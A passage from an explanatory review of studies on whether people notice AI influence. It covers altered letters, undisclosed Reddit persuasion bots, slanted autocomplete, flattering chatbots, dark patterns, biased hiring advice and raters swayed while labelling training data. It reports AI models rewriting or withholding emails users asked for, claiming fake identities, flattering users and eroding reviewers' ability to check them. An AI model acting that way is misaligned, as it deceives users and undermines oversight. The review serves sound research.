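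This looks like choice blindness with a letter instead of a photograph, but Yang did not measure whether people noticed the change. They may have skimmed the letter, noticed the difference and not cared, or decided that a suspension was better. After sending it, 34 of the 45 said their final intention was suspension, and 11 said it was cancellation. Those 11 look like the clearest cases of people who had not noticed, since their letter contradicted what they said they wanted.

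This is doubtful because 26 of the 60 people who got the letter they asked for also gave suspension as their final intention. Only seven of the 60 had sent nothing, so at least 19 had sent a cancellation and then said they wanted a suspension. Letters and intentions disagreed more often when the assistant followed instructions than when it didn't. The investment was imaginary, and many people evidently had no firm intention for the assistant to override, or changed their minds after acting.

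The experiment does show that most people will send a letter that differs from their instructions when the assistant presents it as what they asked for. Real models sometimes write such letters without being scripted to. In another of Yang's tests, a simulated founder talked through a stock market listing with six AI models, decided to keep the company private, and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 attempts, the models wrote that email only 9 times. They withheld the email 45 times, and in the other 36 they wrote that the company was pausing or delaying the listing.

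### Not knowing that the speaker is a machine

People who wrote with an assistant or chose books with a chatbot knew that they were dealing with a computer system, but users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView did not. They post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used more than 30 accounts to post AI-written comments on the forum without disclosing it. Other AI models had read earlier posts by the people the researchers replied to and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025, and Reddit banned the accounts.

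Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed all 1,532. In 42.9%, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or that of a trauma survivor. About 65% appealed to personal experience. Compared with the forum's human users, the AI claimed authority more, disagreed more, and relied more on outside sources than on experience.

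The accounts did receive deltas. A person who awards one is saying publicly that a particular comment moved her, and in which direction, so she is fully aware of being influenced. She also knew that the writer wanted to change her mind, because that is the purpose of the forum. She didn't know that the writer was a machine or that the experiences it described had never happened. An argument from evidence is equally sound whoever makes it, but if a supposed trauma counsellor tells her what he has seen in his patients, her only reason to believe it is that she thinks he was there.

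This kind of ignorance resembles the case of the cigarette warnings paid for by the alcohol lobby and differs from the five kinds in the example of Maria and her essay. It is also easier to correct, since people who learn that a commenter was an AI can then discount the personal experiences it claimed. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the comments, so their analysis can't show how many readers had already guessed that a commenter was an AI.

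### Short tasks and late questions

The experiments with individual participants share several weaknesses, which matter more for their findings about awareness than for those about influence.

| Study | What was at stake | How researchers measured awareness | Comparison for awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Nothing beyond the post | Ratings of the suggestions and of the assistant's effect | None |
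| Salvi and colleagues | A book or a dollar | A direct question, then naming the promoted books | Chatbot and search page without persuasion |
| Sabour and colleagues | Nothing; imaginary problems | Unprompted comments | Neutral assistant |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing; imaginary purchases | Ranking by helpfulness | Customer reviews |
| Yang | Nothing; imaginary investment | Ratings of pressure from the assistant | Assistant that obeyed |

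Most of the tasks were short. People spent about six minutes writing about social media, 11 choosing a book and 16 on the investment. Someone about to spend a month's wages would probably read more carefully than someone finishing a paid online task, and might notice more. Longer use could make people more or less likely to notice influence, but nobody in these studies used an assistant for long enough to show which. A person who talks to the same assistant every day has more chances to spot a pattern in its advice, but may also come to trust it and stop checking.

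Salvi and colleagues accepted only people who had agreed to take part in studies that involve deception, so their participants may have been more suspicious than usual. These participants still seldom reported the chatbot's bias, and ordinary shoppers might report it even less. But people who expect researchers to trick them may treat an odd recommendation as part of the study and see no reason to mention it. Grassi and colleagues heard that explanation from people who had noticed switched pictures and said nothing.

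None of the five experiments could reliably detect such silent noticing, because the researchers asked about awareness only after the task. A shopper may think "it really wants me to buy this one", forget the thought by the time a survey asks about bias ten minutes later, and be counted as never having noticed. Because the researchers asked only once, the experiments also can't show whether people lost an awareness they once had.

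Salvi and colleagues could have learned more by asking everyone, including the people who reported no bias, to pick out the sponsored books. The inattentional blindness experiments used a forced choice of this kind. If those people picked sponsored books no more often than the one in five expected from guessing, that would be much stronger evidence that they had not noticed the persuasion.

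## Do warnings and labels make people aware, and does awareness protect them?

If people don't notice that an AI system is steering them, the obvious remedy is to tell them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of AI systems that adapt to a user's bodily signals, summarises the usual reasoning that people who recognise a persuasive tactic see the message differently, and that a warning can prompt them to argue back. It also notes that disclosing the use of AI often changes people's opinion of a message more readily than it changes what they select or share.

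A warning can fail because people remain unaware of the influence, or because they become aware of it and are swayed anyway. Most warnings also tell people only about the attempt to influence them, not whether it worked.

### Slanted autocomplete, with and without a warning

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published two experiments in March 2026. Some of them had worked on the earlier experiment with posts about social media. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both new experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others saw AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group saw no suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

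People who saw the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so new information can't explain the whole shift. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. Comparing them with everyone who wrote alone isn't a fair test, because they selected themselves. But people who refuse arguments for testing probably like tests less than average to begin with, so the suggestions probably influenced them more than the comparison shows.

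In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received slanted suggestions from an AI moved towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them.

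The researchers warned some of these participants about the bias before they wrote, and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan both that the messages made no dent in the shift and that they didn't reliably reduce it. The second claim is weaker and safer. If the participants formed four equal groups, the shift was half a point, and changes of opinion had a standard deviation of one point, the experiment would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the shift, but only about a 50% chance of detecting a reduction of a third.

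The content of the warning matters too, and accounts of what it said differ. Naaman says his team told people the AI would be biased. Science News Explores compares the warning to OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American says it was about misinformation. Someone who expects mistakes will check facts, but a slanted essay can be factually correct throughout. The result also counts against awareness as a protection only if the warning made people aware of the influence. Michaelsen found that researchers who disclose nudges seldom establish that the disclosure made people aware of them.

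Even people who took in the warning may have had trouble using it. Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in mind. All three causes remain after the warning, because people have still written the essay and seen the arguments.

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that to undo an unwanted influence, people must notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their judgement. A woman who rates fracking at 4 and then learns that her assistant favoured it knows the direction but not the size, because her rating without the assistant might have been 3 or still 4. Learning about an influence afterwards can sometimes help. Explaining to people how false memories arise undid many implanted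 ones, but those people could check each memory for signs of where it came from.

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Lawmakers in several places have proposed or adopted labels for chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three such labels on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest label said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second said that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

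The mildest label had no detectable effect on any measure, perhaps because people already knew they were talking to an AI. The two stronger labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their ratings of its objectivity by 0.11. But these labels did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

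The title claims more than these results support. The stronger labels lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they lowered perceived objectivity, though only the change in objectivity was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out a benefit of 0.15 or more. The plausible ranges for this belief extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so the data don't rule out a benefit of that size. The harshest label's benefit for repairing the relationship, if any, is probably below 0.09, so the evidence that it was ineffective there is firmer.

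Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so it is also unclear how much the flattery influenced them. If it had raised people's belief that they were right by 0.3 standard deviations, for example, a label that lowered that belief by 0.09 would have removed nearly a third of the effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons why labels might change opinions of the chatbot more than its influence:

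- A label affects what people think of the chatbot when they stop to judge it, while flattery may work by making them feel understood. The labels did not change how understood, validated or cared for people felt.
- People may not apply a general warning to themselves. In the third-person effect, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named in 1983, people accept that a message sways others but doubt that it sways them.
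- A label may give people the false impression that they understand how the system works, which could make them rely on it more.

The experiment didn't test any of these. The third-person effect would explain how someone can believe a label completely and still gain nothing from it. She learns that chatbots flatter people who are in the wrong, but she doesn't think she is in the wrong, so she takes the chatbot's agreement as correct. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how much the chatbot had influenced them and how much it would influence others.

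Older evidence suggests that people can discount flattery and still enjoy it. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised people for their performance in a guessing game. The researchers repeatedly told some of them that the praise had nothing to do with how they had played. These people still felt better and rated their own performance higher than people who received neutral feedback.

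### Influence that people recognise

Requarth also describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses whose asking prices researchers had manipulated. The asking prices pulled both groups' estimates towards them about equally. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and cited the houses' features. So the students were more aware of the influence but apparently no better protected from it.

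Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a similar pattern with personalised AI advice. They asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI model, and rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and each had a good case for and against it. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half of the participants, it tied its arguments to details of their lives, such as their job, age, income and values. Separately, it matched its tone to the personality of half of the participants.

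Matching the tone had no reliable effect on rankings. Tying the arguments to people's lives raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. At least 24 of every 59 people who changed their ranking after hearing personalised arguments therefore did so because of the personalisation. People who heard personalised arguments also moved closer to the AI's ranking.

These people noticed what the AI was doing. They gave its advice 5.57 on a seven-point scale for how far it seemed tailored to them and drew on information about them, compared with 3.39 in the other half. They also rated its influence on them higher (5.20 compared with 4.46), and it had in fact influenced them more. But they didn't rate it as significantly more trustworthy, intelligent or correct.

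Rahman and colleagues question whether awareness alone is enough to protect people's autonomy. Their results support that doubt, but they didn't vary how aware people were, so they can't tell how much people would have changed their rankings if they had noticed less of the influence. They also asked about influence only after the second ranking, and the screen had shown each person's first ranking beside the AI's throughout the conversation. Someone who had just swapped two companies could infer from the change that the AI had influenced her, but by then it was too late for that awareness to protect her.

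The participants also had little reason to resist. As far as they could tell, the AI had explained its honest opinion in terms that suited them, and several rankings were defensible. They knew that the AI was influencing them and roughly how, but not why it favoured that ranking or that it would have argued just as firmly for any other.

The size of the influence depends on the measure. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. These ratings moved towards the AI's ranking by almost the same amount with personalised arguments (27.6 points) as without them (27.4). Personalisation may therefore have changed the order of close alternatives without making people much keener on the AI's favourite.

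Less experienced investors said they were influenced more than experienced ones did. They also seemed to be swayed more, though this second difference could be due to chance. This fits poorly with the idea that experts are swayed just as easily but are less willing to admit it.

### Alerts during the conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent case of the reverse, in which people resisted influence without reporting more awareness of it. The study tested defences against dark patterns, which are design features that steer users against their own interests. With a chatbot's help, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation. At ten points, the chatbot had instructions to use a dark pattern such as flattery, favouring a brand, or claiming to have memories. For example, it might warmly praise a hotel when a nearby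 one was cheaper and better rated.

A separate AI model monitored the conversation. In one group, when it detected a dark pattern, an animated dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the person a question about the exchange. People in this group could dismiss the alert, but those in a second group had to write an answer before continuing. Two more groups read about dark patterns before they started, and one of these also had to write an example. The last group had no help.

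| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer | Flagged the dark patterns |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert that required an answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alert significantly reduced compliance. Of the people who got this alert, 13% chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with half of those without help. But they flagged hardly any more messages than the group without help, and afterwards they rated the presence of dark patterns at 3.12 out of 7, compared with 3.51 in that group. With only 30 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly range from about 1.1 points lower to 0.3 points higher with the alert, so the alert probably didn't raise this rating by much.

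The experiment suggests that people can resist without a lasting awareness that they report afterwards, but it doesn't show that they can resist without noticing anything at the time. The dog had already told them, in words, that a message might contain a dark pattern. Flagging it again would have been pointless, which may be why the people who had to answer every alert flagged the fewest messages. Participants may also have known at the time that the hotel's description was one-sided, then rated the whole half-hour conversation as fairly normal.

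Compliance in the other three groups was 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in the group without help, and the two kinds of alert did not differ significantly, so the result does not show that only one kind of help works. Writing an answer may have distracted people, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest, but the difference could also be due to chance.

The monitor also made mistakes. About a third of the alerts that people could dismiss came at points where the researchers had not planned any dark pattern. For most of the planned dark patterns, resisting meant declining the chatbot's suggestion, so frequent alerts could have lowered compliance by making people wary of all suggestions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that such a monitor is a second layer of persuasion, and that a company with other motives could use it to steer people. They want independent auditors to check it.

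### Warnings that did reduce persuasion

The strongest evidence that a warning can protect people comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI model instructed to change their minds. Some first read four sentences explaining that such models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

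The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by an estimated 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take made no significant difference. General trust in AI did not fall significantly. By contrast, the labels on the flattering chatbot lowered people's trust but did not detectably protect them.

The 48% figure, an average of percentages, is less certain than its range suggests. When Orchinik and Rand averaged points instead, the warnings reduced the shift in people's answers by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while people without a warning had moved 8.4 points on average. That suggests a reduction of only about a quarter, though this is a rough check because the two averages weight the topics differently. The AI also usually argued against a person's initial view, so some of the 8.4 points may reflect extreme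 answers drifting back towards the middle, as they tend to do when people answer twice.

The largest reported reduction in influence came from detailed help during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. An interface highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic, and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. People who had this help shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than people who didn't, and they also saw its advice as more biased, so awareness and resistance rose together. In earlier interviews about a prototype, one user said they had felt the chatbot pushing without knowing how, and that the labels made it clearer. But the researchers took both the chatbot's design and the list of tactics to detect from the same earlier study, so manipulation by an unfamiliar chatbot would be harder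 to detect.

Warnings probably worked in some of these studies and failed in others partly because not everyone had something to argue back with. Research on forewarning, including experiments that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1977, suggests that a warning helps because it prompts people to prepare counterarguments. In the political experiments, the AI usually opposed what people already thought, so they had a position to defend. Someone talking to a flattering chatbot would have to argue against herself, and someone writing an essay with slanted autocomplete is presenting the arguments as her own. Someone choosing between unfamiliar books has no position to defend, and labels and a warning had no clear effect on book buyers.

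This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same warning to people whose AI agrees with them and people whose AI doesn't. People in the DISARM interviews had chosen topics they were relatively unsure about, so people may not need a firm opinion if an interface explains what is wrong with each message. Timing doesn't seem decisive, because the political warning came before the conversation and still worked.

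Inoculation goes further than a warning by giving people practice. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the method to the psychologist William McGuire, who proposed in 1961 that exposing people to weakened arguments against their views would help them resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine protects against disease. A 2010 analysis of many such experiments found that the protection extended to arguments the treatment hadn't covered. More recently, researchers showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users, though they mainly measured whether viewers could recognise the techniques.

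Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it. The inoculation helped them tell true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

Practice may also help with AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model in training and were then less susceptible to persuasive AI in several realistic scenarios. Their self-rated knowledge of AI and their trust in it did not explain the effect. Self-rated knowledge may even mislead people. Requarth describes a study in which people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT's help. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but less accurate in judging how well they had done.

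A good defence would also leave people open to sound advice. Orchinik and Rand tested their warning only with an AI trying to change people's minds, and they note that it might also weaken persuasion that benefits people. A warning that halves the effect of a slanted chatbot might also halve the effect of one correcting a false belief.

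## Can people oversee an AI that influences them without their knowledge?

Companies and governments count on users and reviewers to help oversee AI systems. Developers train models on people's ratings, employers have staff review a system's recommendations, regulators act on complaints, and many services rely on users' consent. These checks all depend on the system not having already shaped those people's judgement. A user who has come to like flattery will rate a flattering chatbot highly. Someone who doesn't know that a system steered her has no reason to complain about it and can't meaningfully consent to it.

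Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 job applications into "interview" and "reject" and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who judges each application for herself, and is right 80% of the time, will catch 80 of those errors. If she instead adopts the AI's answer in nine cases out of ten without realising it, she will catch only eight. Her own decisions improve from 80% right to 89%, because the AI is more accurate than she is, but she becomes a much weaker check on it. She also agrees with the AI on 974 applications instead of 740, so an employer who treats agreement as a sign of quality will think the system has improved.

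### Reviewers who follow biased recommendations

Hiring provides some of the clearest evidence on how reviewers behave. In a survey cited by the University of Washington (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, describes an experiment on whether such reviewers correct an AI's racial bias. For well-paid professional jobs, people chose mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time when the AI favoured white candidates, and mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time when it favoured non-white candidates. Without AI, they chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time.

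*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study. The 528 participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four were equally qualified, and their names and student societies showed that two were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The researchers generated the supposed AI recommendations themselves instead of using a live model. The figures of about 90% come from cases in which both recommended candidates were from one group and neither was from the other. When the recommendations were as biased as the real language models the researchers had measured, participants favoured the same group 75% of the time for professional jobs, almost exactly as often as the recommendations did.

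The researchers discarded cases in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, so in the remaining cases people were choosing which one of four equally qualified candidates to leave out. If they chose mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time, white candidates got an interview about 95% of the time and the others about 55%. Without AI, both groups got one about 75% of the time. The gap is smaller than the 90.4% figure suggests, but still serious. US regulators use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate shouldn't be less than four-fifths of another's. Here, the other candidates' rate was less than three-fifths of the white candidates' rate, or about seven-tenths with the more realistic bias.

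Because the candidates were equally qualified, following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment shows that reviewers reproduce an AI's bias in their own choices, but not that they would accept a clearly worse candidate on its recommendation. A reviewer also can't see a pattern of bias in one set of recommendations, just as the shoppers judging stockings couldn't see the effect of position in a single choice.

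The researchers don't report asking participants whether they noticed the bias, so it is unclear how many did. The University of Washington article infers from the gap between 90% and 100% that even when people can recognise bias, their awareness isn't strong enough to cancel it. But the result would also be 90% if four in five people followed the AI and the fifth ignored it and chose at random, even if nobody recognised the bias.

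Participants afterwards rated how important the AI's recommendations were. When the AI strongly favoured candidates who went against racial stereotypes about a job, even people who rated its advice unimportant changed their choices by an average of 49.3 percentage points compared with those they made without AI. When it strongly favoured candidates who fitted the stereotypes, the change among people who gave that rating was only 4 points. People may have underestimated the AI's influence, but they gave one rating for all the recommendations they had seen, including neutral ones, and Wilson and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

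Some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before reviewing the applications. The University of Washington reports that this reduced bias by 13%, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

### Raters who explain answers they did not choose

People who rate AI answers for training may also have trouble keeping track of their own judgements. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the choice blindness procedure to this task. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After four of the choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked and asked them to explain why they chose it. They reported only 18 of the 200 switches, or 9%.

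One participant had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer himself was a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

This was clearly confabulation, but most of the 200 explanations were harder to classify. Only 42 drew on the content of the switched answer, while 69 matched the answer the person had really chosen and 71 were too vague to match either. People whose explanations matched their original choice may have been writing from memory without rereading the page, or may have noticed the switch and ignored it. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches. Nine participants described the switching in a final questionnaire after reporting none of it earlier, which suggests they had noticed it without saying so. The 9% therefore measures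 how often people objected, and probably understates how often they noticed.

Wu argues that it doesn't matter for training whether a rater misses the switch or notices it and says nothing, because the same wrong label ends up in the data. But the switch came after the rater had made a real choice, which ordinary training would already have recorded correctly. Wu acknowledges that raters don't usually have to write explanations, and that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 91%, or any, of the labels used in training are wrong.

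It does suggest that raters would be poor at catching errors in how a platform stores their answers, and such errors happen. Wu describes a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated AI answers. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

The experiment is also an imperfect model of AI influence, because a web page made the switch and no AI tried to persuade anyone. A persuasive AI would act before the rater chose, by making a worse answer look better, so that she sincerely preferred it. Showing her the choice again wouldn't expose the influence, because the choice was her own. To detect it, a developer would need to know which answer she would have chosen without it.

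### What wrong labels do to training

In a separate test, Wu looked at what happens to a reward model if some of its labels are wrong. A reward model learns from people's choices to give each answer a score, and developers then use the scores to train the AI. The usual formula assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

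Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of answers after reversing some of the labels at random. Wu measured the strength of the signal by the average margin, the gap in score between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin in a small model, while halving it in a larger model took 32.6%. Accuracy, the share of new pairs the model ordered correctly, hardly changed. In the small model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

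The formula shows why the margin can fall while accuracy holds steady. If 90% of people prefer A to B, the margin is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Reversing 20% of the labels at random leaves A preferred in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them, and the margin falls by roughly half, to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. A still ranks first because random errors at this rate weaken the preference without reversing it, so steady accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the accuracy test has failed.

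The errors did make the reward models less useful for choosing answers. Wu had another AI model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less these picks improved on a randomly chosen answer. At 50%, the labels carried no information and the picks were no better than random. Even then, the reward model's top score kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who watched only those scores would therefore see what looked like steady progress, even though the chosen answers were not improving.

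The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. If people are easiest to sway when two answers seem about equally good, influence would tend to corrupt the labels whose errors harm the reward model most.

A persuasive AI would push most raters the same way, so their errors wouldn't be random. Suppose 60% of raters would normally prefer an honest answer to a flattering one, but the flattery sways half of them. Then only 30% of raters choose the honest answer, and the reward model learns to score flattery higher. If the test labels come from raters who read the same flattering answers, the model will also pass its accuracy test. Wu avoided this problem by leaving the test labels untouched, but a developer can't do that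 if the AI has influenced all of the raters.

AI models are not an easy substitute for human raters either. Wu had fifteen models choose between answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost never accepted this false claim, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead reported their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

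### Checks that do not depend on noticing

Wu also found that statistical tests could detect reversed labels even when only 10% were wrong, but these tests require training several models or having a reference known to be clean. Similarly, an outsider can measure an AI's influence on people without relying on anyone's awareness, provided they have a point of comparison that the AI has not affected. Records of what the AI said can also help.

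| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record opinions before people use the AI | A change that people have forgotten or deny | Whether the AI caused the change |
| Compare users with a random group that doesn't use it | Average influence, noticed or not | Which people changed, and effects that cancel out |
| Send some cases to reviewers who never see its output | Reviewers drifting towards its answers | Errors that the AI and the reviewers share |
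| Store and examine conversations | What the AI told each person | How much it changed their minds |
| Have a model estimate the change in belief | Conversations that deserve a closer look | Most of the differences between people |

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by a team at Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, an investment or a food supplement, were randomly assigned to discuss it with an AI model or read flip cards, and then gave their opinion again. They could also act on their opinion, for example by donating part of their bonus. This helps show whether a change in stated opinion extends to behavior.

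On policy questions, the AI changed more opinions than the cards did. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows how much more the AI influenced people than slanted text did, and probably understates its total influence. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't assume that test results from one country hold elsewhere.

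Random groups need to be large when the influence is small or affects few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people who hold an opinion, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group. If the chatbot therapist that learned to exploit 2% of its simulated users changed the behaviour of half of those users, the average would move by one percentage point, and researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect it. Tests this large are possible for a company with millions of users but not for a hospital with 30 doctors.

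An employer could check its reviewers more cheaply by sending a random one in 20 sets of applications to staff who see no AI recommendations, then comparing their choices with those of the other reviewers. In the hiring experiment, this comparison revealed the gap between 49% and 90%. The check would miss any bias that the staff already shared with the AI, and it would become less useful as AI spread into the applications themselves. ChatGPT wrote the work histories in that experiment, and many real applicants now use chatbots to write theirs.

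Stored conversations are the easiest evidence to collect, because they require no extra participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports a search of the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. An AI judge found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told the model to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when they had only given it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or acted on them, so counting tactics would have been a misleading way to compare their influence.

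*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden goal, either beneficial or harmful (for example, making the user dependent on it). Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then analysed the transcripts using methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion from four earlier projects.

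Eight of the nine resulting measures barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The exception, a simple rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, correlated at 0.14. The detectors may still be good at spotting manipulation, because a manipulative tactic can fail to change someone's mind and an honest argument can succeed. Some of the movement was also noise that no detector could predict, because people don't place a slider in exactly the same spot twice.

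AI models did better when asked to estimate the change itself. Shen and colleagues gave four models each transcript and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's background and personality scores made no consistent difference.

These predictions are still too rough for judging individuals. The best model's typical error (root mean square) was 20 points, while predicting the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the changes. The models may be more useful for large groups, since the best model's predictions were only 1.3 points too low on average. A company could use such estimates to decide which topics to study with a proper random group, but the estimates can't replace that group because they include any change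 that would have happened without the chatbot. They also covered only the minutes after a conversation.

Developers would have to be careful about training a model to score well on any of these automated checks, because it might learn forms of influence that the check misses. The booking assistant did this when it stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips.

### What EU law prohibits

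Regulators could require checks like these, but most laws on manipulation instead define a forbidden practice and wait for evidence of it. The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
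- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission first published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the ban the same month. In them, the Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if its developer did not intend this.

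The harm condition excludes much of the influence researchers have measured. A regulator could show that the chatbot selling sponsored books changed many customers' choices, but buying a novel they didn't especially want is hardly significant harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses a lower threshold than the Act in its tests, partly because causing participants real harm would be unethical, and partly because small harms to many individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

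The first condition excludes other cases. A hiring system that favours one race can lead a reviewer to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made and seriously harm a rejected applicant. But a biased recommendation isn't obviously a manipulative technique. Discrimination law may cover the outcome, though it wouldn't address the reviewer's loss of independent judgement.

Some laws require intent. Wilson and Caliskan describe a Texas law as prohibiting the intentional use of AI to change people's behaviour, but it covers only systems intended to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. Wilson and Caliskan want legislation to cover unintentional effects too, and more funding for research on how to assess them. Without that research, such legislation would be hard to enforce, because nobody can detect an unintended influence without measuring it.

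Anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority. Authorities can also investigate without a complaint, but if they rely mainly on complaints, they will find the influences that people notice rather than those with the largest effects. Suppose one chatbot sways 300 users, three of whom realise it, and another sways only ten, all of whom realise it. The first has affected 30 times as many people, but only three of them know they have a reason to complain, compared with ten for the second.

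Even a user who suspected that an AI had influenced her would struggle to prove that she would have decided differently without it. But the company may have stored her conversation and may already run randomised experiments to test changes to its product. Authorities could learn more by demanding records of both than by waiting for users to complain.

### What developers promise to test

Google DeepMind and OpenAI treat manipulation very differently in their published safety frameworks. These frameworks describe how the companies test their most advanced models for severe risks and what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

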